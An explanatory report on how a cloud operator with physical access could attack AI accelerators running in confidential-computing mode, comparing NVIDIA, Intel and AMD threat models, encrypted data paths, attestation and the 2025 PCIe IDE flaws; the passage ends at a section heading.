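# Physical attacks by a cloud operator on AI accelerators with encrypted data paths

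## The machine, the operator and the meaning of encrypted data paths

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It is attached to an ordinary server, the host, which has its own processor (CPU), main memory and system software. Many companies that train models rent these machines from a cloud company. Suppose one of them regards its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, as its main secret, and wants to run the model on a rented accelerator in someone else's building. The company can encrypt the weights in transit and on disk, but the arithmetic requires the unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) starts from this difficulty, noting that running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs, and that methods of computing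 on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for models of this size.

The industry's answer is confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a separation of roles in which the cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Recent accelerators have their own TEEs, which can be used with little loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 when running well-configured models.

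The operator is the cloud company or anyone acting from within it. An operator controls the host's software and can also open the server, tap its wires, disturb its power and swap its parts. The question is how much the encryption protects against the operator, and which physical attacks remain. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, says that getting at the data should not be "an economically or logically viable attack", so an attack's cost matters as well as whether it is possible.

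### One prompt, there and back

A prompt leaves the customer's computer encrypted. If that encryption ends at the cloud company's load balancer, the operator can read everything from there on. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, using keys generated there.

At this stage, "inside the TEE" means inside a confidential VM, a virtual machine that the CPU shields from the operator's software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The prompt becomes plaintext here, but only within the sealed CPU. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, encryption engines in the CPU's memory controllers encrypt data on its way to main memory and decrypt it on its way back. Data is plaintext in the CPU's registers and caches but ciphertext in the removable memory modules. Each confidential VM has its own memory encryption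 key.

The accelerator cannot read this private memory, so software in the VM encrypts the prompt again with a session key, a temporary key that the VM and the accelerator agreed on at start-up. It then copies the encrypted prompt into a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that both the accelerator and the operator's software can access. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced this route on an NVIDIA H100. Data passes through the buffer in small pieces. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls while 8.25 GiB came back from a B200. Each call handled about 517 KB, which is the size of the buffer.

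The accelerator fetches the parcel over PCIe, the bus that connects expansion cards to the host. Someone who taps the bus gets the same ciphertext as someone who reads the buffer, plus the size and timing of each transfer and some control data that Gu and colleagues found in plaintext. According to *PipeLLM* (2024), a copy engine in the accelerator then decrypts the parcel and writes the plaintext to the accelerator's memory. In data-center models, this memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in a sealed unit called the package.

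Published accounts disagree about whether HBM is encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) says that NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100) and Blackwell generation (the B100 and B200) restrict who may read HBM but do not encrypt it, so the weights are stored there in plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts HBM, but no cloud company then offered a B100 in confidential mode, so the claim is unlikely to be based on a test. Asad and Grunseid's introduction also lists GPU memory as encrypted, but their itemised list of encrypted boundaries includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between accelerators. The evidence better supports the view that both generations keep HBM in plaintext and protect it with access control.

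The answer returns by the same route under a different session key, since each direction has its own. The weights came in earlier the same way, but they stay in HBM for as long as the service runs, whereas a prompt passes through in seconds.

| Place | Form of the data | Key | How an operator gets at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Ciphertext | Connection key, held in the TEE | Any cable or router on the way |
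| CPU | Plaintext | None | Opening or disturbing the chip, or measuring its emissions |
| Private memory of the confidential VM | Ciphertext | Memory key of that VM | A device between memory module and slot |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Ciphertext, with some control data in plaintext | Session key, one per direction | Host software, or a tap on the bus |
| Accelerator and HBM | Plaintext | None | Opening or disturbing the package, or measuring its emissions |

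### What else is within reach

A large model needs several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. H100s send this data in plaintext, a choice Gu and colleagues attribute to performance, while B200s encrypt it. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that NVIDIA's newly announced Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to configure and restart the machine. It has its own connection to the accelerator. The accelerator's start-up firmware is stored in a flash chip that the operator can rewrite, and the setting that turns on confidential mode is stored in another small memory chip. Gu and colleagues count access to all of these among an attacker's powers, along with the ability to pull the card out of its slot and reassign it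 to another virtual machine.

An operator who controls a chip's supply voltage or clock can push the chip briefly outside its working range so that it makes an error the operator can exploit. This is called fault injection. An operator who only takes measurements can look for a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, traffic patterns, power use or radio emission. Encrypting data on a wire does not stop either attack, because both target a chip while it handles plaintext.

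### Confidentiality, integrity, freshness

"Encrypted" covers three different guarantees, and a given data path may have one without the others.

Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot read the data. For example, an operator who records all the prompts crossing the PCIe bus for a week still cannot tell whether a prompt contains a tax return or a personal letter.

Integrity means that nobody can change the data unnoticed. Without it, an operator could flip some bits of the weights on their way to the accelerator, and the model would run as usual but give wrong answers. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported research in which hacked hardware led chatbots to give faulty and dangerous replies.

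Freshness means that the processor always reads the latest version of the data, not an old copy. If a program overwrites "access allowed" with "access withdrawn" and the operator stops that write from reaching memory, the next read returns "access allowed", which is genuine and correctly encrypted but out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

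De Meulemeester and colleagues also report that the memory encryption of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP lacks freshness, meaning that it does not detect replayed memory. Asad and Grunseid list replay detection among the properties of the TEE they used, but they measured speed and assumed that the security guarantee held. The first account carries more weight because De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked real systems.

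### The same value, written twice

The bus and the host's memory both use the AES cipher, but in different modes, which give them different protection. AES uses a secret key *K* to turn one 16-byte block into another, and the mode determines the input block.

Traffic to the accelerator uses AES-GCM, which Dworkin, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified for the US standards institute NIST as a form of authenticated encryption. Each message gets a number *N* that never repeats. AES encrypts *N* together with a block counter *i*, and the sender combines the result with the data *P* by exclusive-or (⊕), a bitwise addition that undoes itself when repeated:

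C = P ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

The sender also computes a check value over the whole message. Suppose the VM sends the value 42 twice, first as message 7 and then as message 8. The two ciphertexts have nothing visible in common. If an operator alters one, the check value no longer matches. If an operator holds back message 8 and delivers message 7 again, the accelerator rejects it, because both ends advance their number after every message and the accelerator will now accept only message 8. This mode therefore provides all three guarantees for each message.

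The encryption keeps the plaintext secret only if *N* never repeats. If *N* repeats, the AES term is the same in both messages, so XORing the two ciphertexts cancels it and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂, the XOR of the two plaintexts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a single reuse could also let an attacker infer the secret key (in GCM, the key used to compute the check values).

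The CPU's main memory uses AES-XTS or a close relative. Here the varying ingredient is a value *T* computed from the physical address:

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The value 42 has different ciphertext at different addresses, so an operator cannot usefully move ciphertext around. But *T* does not change over time. If the VM writes 42 to an address and later writes 42 there again, memory holds the same 16 bytes of ciphertext both times. This is deterministic encryption, and *Zebrafix* (2025) states that the ciphertext at an address changes if and only if the plaintext does. This reveals very little about a paragraph of text, but it can reveal a secret key if a location holds 0 or 1 depending on the key's next bit. AMD's newer chips hide ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the memory wires.

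AES-XTS has no check value. According to *YAVIN* (2026), it provides confidentiality but not integrity, freshness or replay protection. Some processors add separate integrity checks, but these checks have not provided freshness.

Designers choose deterministic encryption mostly to save space. Naively storing a 12-byte number and a 16-byte check value for every 64-byte line of memory would take up 44% more memory, and the stored numbers would themselves need protection against replay. Intel's older SGX for consumer machines varied its encryption with every write, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) credits that design with resisting the memory attacks disclosed in 2025. The same paper names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of those attacks.

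The host's weaker memory encryption matters for the accelerator because software in the confidential VM also holds the session keys, and it keeps them in host memory. An operator who extracts a session key from there can decrypt the PCIe traffic without breaking AES-GCM or attacking the accelerator.

### Attestation

Encryption doesn't protect a customer who has agreed on keys with an impostor. Attestation, a signed report on a chip's identity, firmware and settings, is supposed to prevent this. Gu and colleagues describe its four steps for the H100.

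1. Identity key. At the factory the maker burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for its public counterpart.
2. Measurement. At start-up the root of trust, the circuit and first code that hold the identity key and check all later firmware, sets off a chain of checks. The chip records hashes, short fingerprints, of its firmware and settings. The report has room for 64 of them.
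3. Signature. The chip signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its burned-in secret and its firmware measurements. The identity key vouches for the attestation key.
4. Check. The customer's software follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, asks whether the maker has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with the maker's published reference values.

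The CPU produces a separate report on the confidential VM, so there are two reports to check. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the secret model stays encrypted until this point. The VM sends a key server its report, which contains a fresh public key. The server checks the report and returns the model's key, encrypted so that only that VM can decrypt it.

A valid attestation report covers firmware and settings, so it can miss an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its slot, which need not alter either. The report also does not establish where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to the customer's network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to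 another machine. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can also forge any report.

### Three attackers

"Physical access" can mean five minutes or five years, and the difference decides which attacks are realistic.

One attacker is an insider with a few minutes at the rack, such as a technician or contractor, or someone who tampers with a memory module before delivery. This attacker cannot set up instruments or experiment, but can fit a device prepared elsewhere. De Meulemeester and colleagues install theirs in minutes on a single visit and do the rest through software. Their attack assumes that the insider or an accomplice also controls the host. Guards and cameras help against this kind of attacker. *TEE Anchor* reasonably points out that installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine, so a tightly guarded data center resists better.

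That argument fails against an operator that keeps the machine for months, because this operator employs the guards. It may be a dishonest cloud company or an honest one under a government order. It can choose which server the customer gets, slow the memory bus to suit its instruments, rewrite flash chips, and repeat a measurement thousands of times. It can also cause faults that *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) classifies as non-invasive, by disturbing the clock or voltage, overheating the hardware, or applying electromagnetic pulses. Its main constraint is that the machine must keep working, or the customer will leave.

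A laboratory willing to destroy chips can open the package, aim a laser at the circuits, place probes on internal wires or modify the silicon. Gu and colleagues treat opening the package as outside the threat model because the dense layers make it difficult and the attempt will quite likely ruin the chip. A ruined chip is also a poor source of a customer's data, because the contents of HBM and the session keys are lost when the power goes off. The burned-in identity key survives a power cut, however, and a laboratory that destroyed one accelerator to extract it could sign false reports in that accelerator's name until the maker revoked its certificate.

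## What the chip makers promise and what they exclude

The H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains how the mode works and which attacks it should withstand. Later NVIDIA documents mostly repeat or amend this white paper, so it is the easiest place to check the company's promises.

### From power-on to the first prompt

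NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware that runs on the H100's internal controllers, and the root of trust checks the signatures before it runs. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. An operator can rewrite the flash chip on the card, but the accelerator will not run anything NVIDIA has not signed. Old firmware with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, which is one reason the customer should also check the version in the attestation report.

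The operator's software turns on confidential mode, and the change takes effect at a reset. During the reset, a lock blocks access to the accelerator's memory until the firmware has wiped it, along with the registers and the small working memories on the chip. Nertney presents this as a defence against cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what the previous user left in memory before it fades.

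The firmware then sets up a firewall around a protected region of HBM. The firewall blocks access from the host over PCIe and from other accelerators over NVLink. Programs running on the accelerator work on plaintext inside the region. Only the copy engines may move a program's data out, and they encrypt it on the way.

The driver in the confidential VM and the accelerator then set up keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a number computed from its own secret. Both can then compute the same shared secret, but an operator who recorded both numbers cannot. The attestation report lets the VM verify that it made this exchange with a genuine H100 and not with a device the operator put in between. The driver and the accelerator derive the session keys from the shared secret. Different parts of the driver use different keys, and each channel into the accelerator has its own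 message counter.

From here on, the customer's data and the programs and commands for the accelerator enter the bounce buffer encrypted with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key. Gu and colleagues found that the bookkeeping data stays unencrypted for the queue that carries the driver's requests to the accelerator's firmware.

The H100's confidential mode also disables JTAG, a debugging port through which engineers can inspect a chip's internals, and the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the accelerator is computing. The server's management controller can still check the card's health but cannot reach customer data. When the driver shuts down, the session keys disappear, and another reset must wipe the accelerator before it can open a new session.

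An operator could instead choose a developer mode, which leaves the performance counters on. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an accelerator in this mode already has its ready-for-work flag set, so a customer who skips attestation might notice nothing. Attestation will fail if the customer runs it.

### A message captured, changed and replayed

Suppose message 1,041 from the VM to the accelerator contains the text "pay 100". The operator has put a bus analyser, a common tool for debugging PCIe hardware, between the host and the card.

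The operator first tries to read the message and gets only ciphertext.

The operator then tries to change it. Encryption alone would be a poor defence here if the operator could guess the wording. Because AES-GCM encrypts by exclusive-or, a change *d* to the ciphertext makes the same change to the plaintext:

(C ⊕ d) ⊕ AES_K(N, i) = P ⊕ d

The character codes for 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so flipping one bit in the right place would turn "pay 100" into "pay 900". Nertney says such tampering is highly unlikely to have a predictable result even without a check value, but that is wrong for this mode. The check value stops the attack. The accelerator computes its own check value from the ciphertext it receives and reports an error if this differs from the one sent with the message. The operator cannot supply a matching check value without the session key.

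Finally, the operator delivers the original message a second time, hoping for a second payment. The accelerator has already accepted message 1,041 and moved its counter to 1,042. It decrypts using its own counter and ignores any number the sender supplies. The old message was encrypted under 1,041, so the check fails again.

The operator can still throw messages away or cut the power. NVIDIA leaves such denial of service out of scope.

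The scheme depends on never using a counter value twice with the same key, because repeated values would expose data. Nertney says that the counter has 96 bits and that NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the values run out. But according to the 2025 release notes, key replacement did not yet work on Blackwell or in the H100's eight-GPU mode, and in the eight-GPU mode an application would crash when its counter ran out. The crash would safely prevent values from being reused. At a million messages a second, a full 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 quadrillion years, so NVIDIA's warning makes sense only if part of the 96 bits is fixed and the part that counts is much shorter.

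### The 2023 promise

Nertney lists three goals for the H100. The first two are that the host must not be able to read or alter the customer's code and data. The third, under the heading of basic physical attacks, is that "Interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or ..." DDR is the standard type of main memory in servers.

The white paper's threat model includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. The paper does not define "basic" or "sophisticated". Interposers clearly count as basic, but readers have to guess how other physical attacks are classified.

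NVIDIA's article *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, published the month after the white paper, lists "physical attacks" as in scope without the white paper's qualifier. The white paper is more careful and is the better guide. Someone who read only the article would expect much more protection than the white paper describes.

Nertney writes that HBM, the memory inside the package, "is considered secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers", and that NVIDIA does not encrypt it. The argument is that an interposer needs a socket or slot, and HBM has neither.

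The other reason for leaving HBM unencrypted is performance. Nertney mentions plaintext HBM while explaining why memory bandwidth is the same in confidential mode as in normal mode. *CloakLM* says explicitly that encrypting each access would add prohibitive overhead, because the accelerator reads the weights from HBM every time it runs the model.

HBM encryption would need dedicated circuits, because software could never keep up with the memory's bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted PCIe path of a B200, where one CPU core does the host's share of the encryption. VentureBeat gives HBM bandwidth as roughly 8 TB per second for the Blackwell generation, or 800 times as much. Blackwell does have encryption circuits on its NVLink connections, which carry up to 1.8 TB per second, but HBM would need more than four times that capacity. Such circuits would use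 a lot of silicon and power, but "prohibitive" looks too strong for encryption without check values. It is more plausible for a scheme that also guarantees integrity and freshness, because check values and counters would also take up scarce HBM.

Another NVIDIA product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts its traffic with external memory, according to the 2025 release notes. Its memory chips sit outside the package, where a probe can reach the wires. This suggests that ease of access was a major factor in NVIDIA's decisions about which memory to encrypt.

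### What Intel and AMD promise for the host

An H100 in confidential mode needs a host CPU with its own TEE, so the CPU makers' threat models matter as much as NVIDIA's.

Intel's white paper on TDX describes a defence against "limited forms of attacks" by people with physical access to memory. These include cold-boot attacks and capturing, modifying or relocating memory contents on the wires. The paper states that TDX does not defend against physical replay. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, likewise lists memory probing and swapping memory modules as simple physical attacks that TDX should resist. But in *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing*, Intel (2025) puts interposer attacks outside what its AES-XTS memory encryption protects. It says this encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers.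 Intel traces this position to a 2021 publication on SGX, its TEE for individual programs.

The statements are compatible if "probing" means capturing the memory's contents once, which yields little besides ciphertext. An attacker who records traffic on the memory bus for hours can exploit the deterministic encryption. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It says this mode helps against interposers that redirect memory accesses, but does not claim that it stops replay.

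Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for AMD, listed "offline" attacks such as cold boot as the only physical attacks it should prevent. An interposer works while the machine is running, so it is excluded. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* applies the same exclusion to hardware that makes two addresses lead to the same memory. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* paraphrases the company's reason, which is that such attacks are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources.

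AMD may be changing which attacks it excludes. Its feature table for server processors lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as new in the EPYC 9006 generation. The table gives no details, so customers can't yet tell whether these mitigations protect against an interposer.

### The promise about DDR memory

NVIDIA's promise that a DDR interposer cannot leak anything must refer to the host, because the H100 has no DDR memory. Nertney leaves the protection of host memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". But AMD has excluded such attacks since its SEV-SNP white paper of January 2020, and Intel dates its own exclusion to 2021, so neither company guaranteed the protection that NVIDIA's promise depended on when NVIDIA made it in 2023.

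The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeated NVIDIA's promise in August 2025 and extended it to Blackwell. The 2023 version required SEV-SNP on hosts with AMD processors, but the 2025 version requires only the older SEV and recommends SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. In October 2025, both CPU makers restated their exclusions, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did so for newer DDR5 machines.

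Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's threat model as inheriting the assumptions of TDX and SEV and adding to them. Read charitably, NVIDIA promises only what the underlying CPU can deliver, and the DDR clause is subject to Intel's or AMD's exclusions. NVIDIA's white papers do not include those exclusions. The omission matters for the accelerator too, because the host's memory holds the session keys that protect the PCIe traffic.

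### Which links each generation encrypts

The 2023 white paper lists both NVLink and PCIe as connections that an attacker might tap. Its remedy for NVLink was safe but slow. The copy engines encrypted data bound for another accelerator and wrote it to a bounce buffer in unprotected accelerator memory.

NVIDIA then introduced a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper accelerators. In its introduction to the mode, NVIDIA acknowledges that NVLink lies outside the trust boundary and should carry only encrypted data. But to avoid the delay of encryption, the mode "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", and the data crosses in plaintext. The wires are as exposed as before, so the customer has to assume that nobody is tapping them.

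A user asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* said yes, but listed three practical obstacles. An analyser for a proprietary link may be hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The reply also said that the mode explicitly trades security for performance to meet customer demand. These obstacles would stop a technician with five minutes of access, but an operator who keeps the server for months could overcome the first two mainly by spending money.

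Nertney and Mandakolathur's revision is inconsistent about NVLink. They drop NVLink from the example of a tapped connection and state that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode. A few pages later, they still say that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, and the same white paper describes up to eight Blackwell accelerators in one confidential VM with NVLink encrypted. But the release notes from the same month allowed only one B200 per confidential VM, so there was no NVLink traffic to encrypt. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found NVLink missing on an eight-GPU machine but later confirmed that encryption worked with driver version 590. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed NVLink encryption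 for the B200 and the B300.

The forum thread also included a promise that performance would not degrade on Blackwell, but in a 2026 test on B300s, NVIDIA itself measured throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the load. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 10 to 13% when training on eight B200s, and attributed them entirely to encrypted traffic between the accelerators.

One large group of Blackwell machines lacked a necessary part. NVIDIA's rack-sized Blackwell systems use its own Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's 2026 article *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* marks confidential computing as not available on Grace. The successor, Vera, supports it. The article names four protections for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack:

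- TDISP, a protocol for admitting a device into a confidential VM
- PCIe encryption in the link hardware
- encryption of the links between CPUs and accelerators
- encryption of NVLink between accelerators

VentureBeat's summary that the rack encrypts every bus goes further than this list. All four items concern connections between chips or devices, and the list omits the wires between the accelerator and its HBM and between the Vera CPU and its memory modules. NVIDIA says on its product page that the rack protects accelerator memory, but on the H100 "protected" memory meant plaintext behind a firewall.

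The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* claims that the B100 does, but NVIDIA's documents do not support this. The 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not in the B200 entry on the preceding page. NVIDIA would presumably have announced the feature if it had added it to its flagship. The evidence for Rubin is thinner, but it also suggests that the HBM is not encrypted.

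| Data path | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host to accelerator | Encrypted through the bounce buffer | Same, or encryption in the link hardware if CPU and software support it | Encryption in the link hardware |
| NVLink between accelerators | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, once the driver supported it | Encrypted |
| Accelerator to HBM | Plaintext | No encryption documented | Not among the listed protections |
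| Host CPU to its memory | Encrypted by Intel or AMD, with their exclusions | Same; no confidential computing on Grace | Vera supports confidential computing; memory wires not among the listed protections |

### A chip without the two weak points

Plaintext HBM and dependence on the host CPU are design choices, and at least one accelerator avoided both. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani et al., 2023) describes a TEE added to the IPU, an AI processor from the British company Graphcore. The IPU's working memory is on the same piece of silicon as its processing cores, so there are no separate memory stacks. Code and data stay encrypted everywhere outside the chip. The customer's software prepares the encrypted material in advance, and the chip's own root of trust controls its release, so the host needs no TEE. An attacker who put an interposer on the host's memory would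 therefore find no session keys there.

The drawback is that the chip, the GC200, holds only about 0.9 GB, compared with 80 GB of HBM on an H100. A model that fits on one H100 might need to be spread over dozens of IPUs or streamed in piece by piece. The TEE was also experimental. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on a development board, where it slowed training by less than 5%.

AMD sells both host CPUs and accelerators that compete with NVIDIA's, but its published material on confidential computing mostly covers the CPUs. Its processors from the EPYC 9005 generation on support TDISP and can admit an accelerator that implements the same protocol. VentureBeat contrasts AMD's Helios rack with NVIDIA's because Helios uses open interconnect standards, but that comparison doesn't establish how much of the rack's traffic AMD encrypts.

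### The case for stopping at the package

The chip makers have good reasons to limit what they promise. Without confidential mode, anyone with administrator rights on the host can use software to copy a customer's prompts and weights, remotely and on thousands of machines at once. Confidential mode prevents this and also defeats a standard bus analyser on PCIe. The remaining attacks require someone to be at the machine with special equipment. They cost far more per victim, leave physical traces, and put more people in a position to report them.

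Stronger protection against physical attacks would have drawbacks for every customer. Encrypting HBM would take silicon and power from computation, and freshness protection for the host's memory would take up space and slow each access. Most customers worry about a stolen administrator password or a curious employee, and few expect their cloud company to take servers apart. A hospital gains a great deal from using an H100 in confidential mode, even with HBM in plaintext. The makers could also argue that locks and cameras already guard data centers, so paying for the same protection twice is wasteful.

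This case is strong for prompts but much weaker for weights. To steal a million customers' prompts, an operator would have to physically attack a great many machines. Every machine that serves a model holds the same weights, so a successful attack on one accelerator is enough to steal them. The operator can also practise on spare cards first.

Data center guards do not protect customers when the operator is the adversary. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and suggests that owners use certificates to identify the machines they control. This can show a customer that a server belongs to a known company, but it does not protect the customer from that company. NVIDIA's newer "Confidential Bare Metal" offering has the same limit. It gives an AI laboratory control of all the software on a dedicated machine and keeps the infrastructure provider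 outside the trust boundary, but a provider that houses the machine can still physically open it.

### Between the document and the machine

A white paper describes what engineers intended. AMD's own paper of January 2020, also titled *AMD SEV-SNP*, opens with a notice that its descriptions are goals rather than guarantees. Nertney's paper warned that early releases might not support all of its claims. This kind of gap occurred with Blackwell's NVLink encryption, which was part of the design but not yet available in the August 2025 driver. A customer who wants to know what protects a particular machine has to check the driver's release notes and the machine's attestation report.

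Readers also can't determine from a document how difficult an attack is. Terms such as "common" and "everyday" tools describe the equipment market at the time of writing and become less accurate as tools get cheaper. None of the three companies specifies a budget, a number of hours or a level of skill in its exclusions, so readers could disagree in good faith about whether a given attack broke a promise.

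Fault injection is the clearest example. NVIDIA's August 2023 article mentions "fault injection countermeasures" among the features of its earlier GPU generations but does not describe them. Neither white paper lists fault injection as a threat. Injecting faults by disturbing a chip's supply voltage might count as basic because it does not require opening the package, or as sophisticated because it takes skill and many attempts. An operator controls the power supply of every accelerator in the building, and NVIDIA's published threat model does not make clear whether the H100 is meant to withstand an operator who misuses it.

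## Tests of the encrypted links: the PCIe standard and a running H100

Either software or hardware can encrypt the traffic between a host and an accelerator. On the H100, software encrypts each message before it enters a bounce buffer. In the hardware method, the PCIe ports at both ends encrypt every packet. Intel engineers have found three flaws in the standard for port encryption. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have examined the software method on a working H100.

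### How IDE protects a packet

PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains PCIe, calls the standard's port encryption Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). IDE uses AES-GCM, according to *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. A PCIe packet has a header, which gives its type and address, and often a payload of data. The sending port encrypts the payload and computes a check value over the whole packet, and the receiving port rejects the packet if the value doesn't match. Headers normally stay readable, although the standard has an option to encrypt part of them.

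Two ports that share keys form a stream. SemiWiki describes two ways to set one up. Link IDE covers a single hop, so a switch on the route has to decrypt each packet and encrypt it again. Selective IDE covers the whole route between host and device, so switches forward packets they cannot read. Customers who distrust the operator need selective IDE wherever there is a switch, because the operator owns the switch. A stream becomes insecure if a check fails. An operator can easily make a check fail, but this only causes an outage.

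Keeping packets in order is harder because PCIe allows some packets to overtake others. A write must be able to pass a stalled read request, or the link could lock up. Each port counts packets, much as the H100 counts messages, so a repeated or missing packet causes a check to fail. To allow for overtaking, IDE numbers writes, read requests and replies separately.

If writes and replies were only numbered separately, an attacker could hold back a write and let a later reply through, because each would still be next in its own sequence. Cadence, which sells chip-testing tools, describes an extra counter that tracks writes across the whole stream. Ports compare the counter's values to detect a packet that has overtaken a write it should have followed.

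### How TDISP uses it

IDE protects packets, while TDISP, the protocol for admitting devices, controls which device may reach which confidential VM. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) explains that TDISP builds on IDE and on an older standard that lets one physical device appear as several, so a VM can be given a single part of a device.

Gu and colleagues describe how a VM admits a device. A trusted component supplied with the CPU requests signed proof of the device's identity and firmware. The component checks this proof against its security policy and passes the proof to the VM, which makes the final decision. Once the VM accepts the device, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. On Intel machines, the device's packets carry a mark called the T-bit. The host's IOMMU, a unit that controls which memory each device can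 reach, limits the device to the VM that accepted it.

Slides from Future Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, add that TDISP protects the interfaces through which software controls the device. It uses a fixed set of states and permitted transitions so that an operator cannot have a device approved in one configuration and then use it in another.

This arrangement removes the bounce buffer. *Confidential LLM Inference* names IDE as the way to avoid the H100's slow PCIe transfers. Without the buffer, the operator's software can no longer read the ciphertext from shared memory, so the operator would have to tap the bus to get it.

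But direct access to private memory also makes a misdelivered packet more dangerous. On an H100, each message has a check value, which the accelerator or the VM's software verifies after the message crosses the bus. If an attacker rearranged the message's packets, that check would fail. With IDE alone, data that the receiving port accepts goes straight into private memory without another check.

### Genuine packets at the wrong time

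CERT/CC published the three flaws in December 2025. An attacker can exploit any of them without breaking AES, by delaying or reordering genuine packets so that the receiver accepts data that is out of date or meant for someone else.

**CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering.** Suppose an accelerator writes an answer into the VM's memory, and the VM then checks whether the accelerator has finished. If the reply "finished" overtakes the answer, the VM reads whatever was in that memory before, perhaps the answer to an earlier prompt. The counters should catch forbidden reordering like this, but the specification omitted a check at the receiving port, so some reordering can go unnoticed. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes the gap to insufficient guidance on packet order and on keeping tags (the numbers that match replies to requests) unique.

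**CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection.** Suppose the VM requests data under tag 17, and an attacker on the bus holds back the reply. The VM's side eventually times out, releases the tag, and reuses it for a different request. The attacker then releases the old reply, and the receiver accepts it as the answer to the new request. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) describes this flaw. Encryption doesn't expose the substitution because the reply is genuine. AMD adds that the data can end up in the wrong security context, for example with another VM.

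In CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection, an attacker delays a posted packet (a write that needs no reply) sent by an accelerator serving customer A. The operator then reassigns the accelerator to customer B. If the ports neither clear out old packets nor change their keys during the handover, they may accept A's write in B's session. If the ports change keys in time, the old write fails its check.

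The last two flaws are worse for a customer because data can cross from one protected environment to another. The Hacker News quotes PCI-SIG as warning that all three flaws could expose systems to an adversary able to "breach isolation between trusted execution environments". An attacker can only choose when certain genuine packets arrive, not write arbitrary values, but that could be enough to feed a model an old input or make a program act on an outdated permission.

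### Low or medium severity

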